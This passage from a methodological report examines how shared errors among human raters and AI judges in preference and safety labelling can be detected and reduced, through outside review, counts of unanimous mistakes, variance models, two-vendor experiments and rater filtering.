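The simplest test is to have other people label some of the same items, preferably ones on which the original raters were unanimous. Developers who do this often send out the items on which their raters disagreed, which helps settle close calls but misses most shared errors.

In the earlier example, where a guideline misled raters on one item in five, all five raters agreed on 37 percent of items. Of those unanimous labels, 17.7 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent when errors were independent. If a developer sends 200 unanimous items to an outside expert who is right 95 percent of the time, the expert will disagree with about 42 of the labels if the guideline is misleading and about 13 if errors are independent. Checking 200 items can therefore give strong evidence about whether the raters share an error.

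Outside raters can help detect a shared error only if they are independent of its suspected cause. New raters from the same vendor can reveal the quirks of particular people, but not errors caused by the vendor's training. OpenAI's held-out raters, for example, came from the same vendors as its original contractors. Similarly, experts who helped write the guidelines will probably repeat the guidelines' mistakes.

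Hiding the existing label from reviewers also helps. *JABER* proves that asking a reviewer for a fresh label can separate truth from shared bias where asking whether the existing label is right can't, provided the bias affects the two tasks differently. Approval can barely depend on whether the label is right. In one adversarial set of comparisons, follow-up judgments by AI models supported the first judgment 68.8 percent of the time when it was right and 68.5 percent of the time when it was wrong. The practical gain from *JABER*'s method is less clear. On 40 factual claims, with AI judges that saw the same misleading background text, the method made no errors, and a version that ignored shared bias made one.

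### Counting the items that everyone gets wrong

A developer with trustworthy answers for a sample of items can compare the number of items that every rater got wrong with the number expected if raters erred independently. Kohli did this for nine AI judges on 1,000 language-inference items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The Dawid–Skene method and an accuracy-weighted vote recovered at most 11 percent of what the panel lost to correlation, even with the correct answers available.

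Hard items also produce joint mistakes, so Kohli had to rule out difficulty as the cause. Kohli sorted items into three difficulty levels by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of the same level. Shuffling preserves each judge's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Three levels are fairly coarse, and finer ones explained somewhat more of the loss but left most of it unexplained.

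The pattern of joint mistakes can suggest a cause. In half of their mistakes on those 51 items, the judges saw a contradiction where there wasn't one, although contradictions made up only a sixth of the correct answers. In preference data, a developer might find that most of the unanimous mistakes favour the longer or more hedged answer.

When labels have two options, the number of items that every rater gets wrong can also show whether difficulty alone explains the shared error. If five raters are each wrong 30 percent of the time and err independently, all five will be wrong on about 2 items in 1,000. Difficulty can raise this number, but a rater who finds an item impossible can still guess, which limits the increase. The number is highest when raters guess on 60 percent of the items and are always right on the rest, which makes all five wrong on 0.6 × 0.5⁵, or about 19 items in 1,000.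 In the earlier examples, it is 9 for the pool with hard and easy items and 66 for the guideline that misleads on one item in five. A count well above 19 means that something makes raters do worse than guessing on some items, or that they copy one another.

There appears to be no published estimate of how strongly human raters' errors are correlated in preference or safety data. Kohli estimates that the human annotators' labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. However, the human estimate is for language inference, and it is based on the share of annotators who chose each label, not on records of each annotator's choices. Kohli also treated the human majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most annotators shared would not have counted as an error.

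At least one publicly available safety dataset, DICES, could be used to measure shared error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that the dataset has 123 raters and 350 conversations, with 94 percent of the possible labels present and at least 104 labels per conversation. Safety experts labelled the same conversations, so a researcher could count how often nearly all the raters disagreed with the experts. This would measure error only by the experts' standard, which some of the raters might reasonably reject.

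### Separating the rater, the vendor and the guideline

A variance model can estimate how much each cause contributes. In its simplest form, it treats each score as a sum:

score = item + guideline version + vendor + rater + noise

The model estimates how much scores vary because of each term. Suppose that, leaving aside differences between items, guideline versions account for 3 percent of the variance, vendors for 2 percent, raters for 4 percent and noise for the remaining 91 percent. (These figures are invented.) If 40 raters from two vendors then produce 40,000 labels under one version of the guidelines, the average score has this variance:

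0.03/1 + 0.02/2 + 0.04/40 + 0.91/40,000 ≈ 0.041

Noise causes most of the variation between single labels but adds little to the uncertainty about their average. Doubling the number of raters would reduce the average's variance only from 0.041 to 0.0405, while going from two vendors to four would reduce it to 0.036. The largest part of this variance comes from the guidelines, even though their effect on any one label seems small.

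If one vendor always used the old guidelines and another always used the new ones, no model can separate the vendor's effect from the guidelines' effect. Two vendors also provide only one difference to measure, which gives a very poor estimate of how much vendors vary in general. The sum above covers only general strictness or generosity. Finding a rule that misleads raters about hedged answers requires an extra term that lets the guidelines' effect depend on whether an answer hedges.

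### Two pools and two sets of guidelines

An experiment can separate the effects of the rater pool and the guidelines more reliably than records of past projects can. Suppose a developer suspects that its raters overvalue caution. It selects 400 pairs of answers, each with one hedged and one direct. Pool A comes from its usual vendor, and pool B comes from a different vendor with its own trainers. Version 1 of the guidelines rewards caution, while version 2 rewards it only when the question is uncertain.

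The developer randomly assigns half of each pool to each version, so nobody sees both. Each of the four groups has 20 raters. Each rater labels 20 pairs, so each group covers all 400 pairs once. The experiment needs 80 people and 1,600 labels. For four possible results, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the hedged answer.

| A, version 1 | A, version 2 | B, version 1 | B, version 2 | Likely explanation |
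|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 | 65 | 50 | The rule about caution changes both pools' choices |
| 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 | The pools differ in background, training or working conditions |
| 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Pool A reads version 1 in its own way, perhaps because of a trainer's ruling |
| 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | Hedged answers really are better in 65 percent of pairs, or all four groups share a bias |

These results don't show which labels are right. If version 1 raises the figure from 50 to 65, the rule matters, but the raters using version 2 may be the ones making the mistakes. The developer needs an outside judgment on at least some of the pairs, especially when nothing changes. Two vendors' raters may still share errors because they went to similar universities, worked for the same companies, or read the same advice about what a good chatbot answer looks like.

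An experiment of this size can detect only large effects. With modest correlation within each rater's work, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the average effect of the guidelines or the pool, and about 6 for the difference between the guidelines' effects in the two pools. A 15-point average effect of the guidelines would be clear, but a 15-point effect that appeared in only one pool would be less certain. Reliably detecting a 3-point shift, such as the one hypothesized for raters under strain, would take roughly seven times as many raters and labels.

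Two groups of raters could also each choose the hedged answer half the time but in different pairs of answers, so the developer should compare labels pair by pair as well as on average. To interpret that comparison, it needs to know how often raters in the same group disagree, which requires labels from at least two raters per pair in each group.

### A partial example from 2025

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) varied both the task and the annotators in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper from CoMeDi, a workshop on disagreement in labelling. They took 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 computer science students. Two students labelled each item in two formats at different times. In one format they rated each answer from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better of two answers and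 recorded how much better it was.

Agreement was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, but the formats were not interchangeable. When the researchers converted each student's ratings into preferences, these matched the same student's direct choices only 60 percent of the time. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and outright reversals were much rarer. Only about a quarter of the items on which two students disagreed strongly in one format also drew strong disagreement in the other, perhaps twice what chance would give.

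Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because no student did the same format twice. People change some answers when they repeat a task, even in the same format, and with two labels per item, a single changed answer can turn agreement into disagreement. Without a same-format repeat for comparison, one can't tell how much of the difference the format caused.

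The study compared student annotators with language models. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and dated from 2024 or earlier. Most pairs of models agreed with each other more than the students did, with kappas above 0.8, but the models' labels matched the students' only moderately.

All 33 students took the same course and attended the same one-hour training session, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions general, so the study could not detect anything that the course or the session taught everyone. A full version of the two-by-two design would have needed a second set of instructions and a second class with a different teacher.

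### What developers would have to record

These tests require information that a finished preference dataset often lacks: an anonymous ID for each rater, the vendor's name, the version of the guidelines in force when the rater made the label, and some items that several people labelled. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that checking raters' consistency requires repeated items, reworded items and a random presentation order. They note that in most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates an output twice.

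Collecting all this is cheap compared with collecting the original labels, since most of it is bookkeeping. The extra labels cost more than the bookkeeping. If a project has 40,000 items with one label each, having four more people each label the same 1,000 items adds 10 percent to the labelling budget.

Developers may well keep such records privately, but they publish very little. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each of six families of models and found detailed answers only in early documents about GPT, Claude and Llama. Of the projects surveyed, only InstructGPT released its guidelines as a document. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, but did not report how many people made them. Of the companies surveyed, only Anthropic published preference data from its surveyed models, about 160,000 comparisons. One person rated each comparison, by design,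 so nobody can use the data to measure whether raters make the same mistakes.

The survey, which Chalkidis last updated in September 2025, suggests several reasons for the decline: companies want to protect a competitive advantage, their reports now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, and they rely more on AI-generated labels. Lambert adds that vendors' standard contracts often prohibit customers from releasing what they make with the data.

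### Spreading the work across people and vendors

The most direct way to reduce a pool's dependence on a few people is to cap how much each person can contribute. Suppose Anthropic's researchers had kept at most 300 red-team attacks from each worker, and that the 50 or so most prolific workers had each made the same number of attacks. The cap would have removed about 40 percent of the data. But at an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the remaining success ratings would carry as much information about the average rating as 4,400 independent ratings, up from 3,500 for the full dataset.

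Throwing away attacks that are useful for other purposes would be wasteful. It would be better to set the cap beforehand and hire more people, or to keep everything and give prolific workers' labels less weight when estimating averages. However, each new person needs training, and the most prolific workers may also be the most skilled. A cap also can't remove errors that come from the guidelines.

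Using several vendors reduces the influence of any one vendor's training. If vendors' biases are independent and equally large, using two vendors halves the variance of the average bias, and using four cuts it to a quarter. But vendors that recruit from the same marketplaces and apply the same instructions will have similar biases, so the real gain is probably smaller. Using several vendors is also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, with delivery over six weeks. The first weeks are partly spent on calibration, and buyers discard more of the early data, so a developer that splits its order between two vendors pays for this period twice.

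A cheaper option is to keep one main vendor and send a few percent of the items to a second. This barely reduces the effect of the main vendor's labeling habits on the data, but it lets the developer compare those habits with another vendor's.

Developers could vary the examples in their guidelines at almost no cost. If each rater saw a random selection from a large set of worked examples, an accidental pattern in one selection would influence only some of the raters. This idea is promising because Parmar and colleagues found that workers copy the phrasing of examples, but it is unclear whether it would work for people who only compare answers. It would also let developers continually test how their examples affect the labels. Developers should vary only the incidental features of examples, since two selections that imply different rules would make the labels inconsistent.

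### Recruiting more widely

A broader pool is the usual answer to demographic skew, but it may produce worse data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly used US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. When they tried the general and international workforce, they found the quality of the data "considerably lower". They based this on spot checks, not a systematic study, and don't explain what was wrong with the data. If they judged the wider pool by its conversations, as they did their regular workers, people with less fluent English would have seemed worse even if they were equally good at picking the better answer.

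An unscreened pool probably contains more careless people, but extra labels can remove careless mistakes that differ from person to person. So a developer would have to measure both the error rate and the correlation between raters' errors to know whether a wider pool with several labels per item was worse than a narrow pool with one.

The largest recent effort at broad recruitment is Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) presented in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has almost 200,000 comparisons by annotators in five countries. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If annotators must choose between answers that all reflect similar values, people with different values cannot show it, and their labels look alike. Recruiting a varied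 pool may therefore achieve little unless the answers vary too, so the researchers had models produce deliberately contrasting ones.

### Keeping individual labels

Many datasets record only the majority label, so most of these tests can't be run on them. Keeping each rater's label adds almost no expense, and it lets later users reweight raters, look for suspicious patterns, or drop the labels that depended on a bad rule. Keeping the labels doesn't reduce shared error by itself.

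Individual labels also reveal annotators' stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined a dataset in which four annotators judged how one sentence relates to another. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Replacing one person with another would therefore have changed the labels.

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. A developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should be women or Black, and the system predicts the verdicts of juries drawn to match. When practitioners specified juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications.

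The method makes explicit whose judgment counts, and changing the jury doesn't require new labels. However, it needs a dataset with many identifiable annotators, and it can only draw on opinions they have already expressed. If every annotator misread the same instruction, every jury would repeat the mistake. Choosing jurors by demographic group is also a crude way to balance their opinions.

### Quality filters also change the verdict

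To reduce noise, developers commonly remove raters whose answers seem unreliable, but this can shift a pool's judgments in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for people who gave very different scores to similar prompts. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

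Raters who were less consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other raters. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore made the pool stricter and flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

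Part of the link between consistency and strictness might come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Some of the similar prompts also differed enough in meaning to deserve different scores. A filter based on consistency could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions along with people who aren't paying attention. Even if it removes only careless people, the remaining labels come from a stricter group than the developer recruited.

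Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect a rater who consistently applies the wrong interpretation, such as taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader. If most of the pool shares that interpretation, filtering by consistency will keep those raters and may remove some who were less sure of it. A developer can at least compare the verdicts before and after filtering, and have outsiders label the items whose verdicts changed. Whether this filtering produces a better reward model is still an open question.
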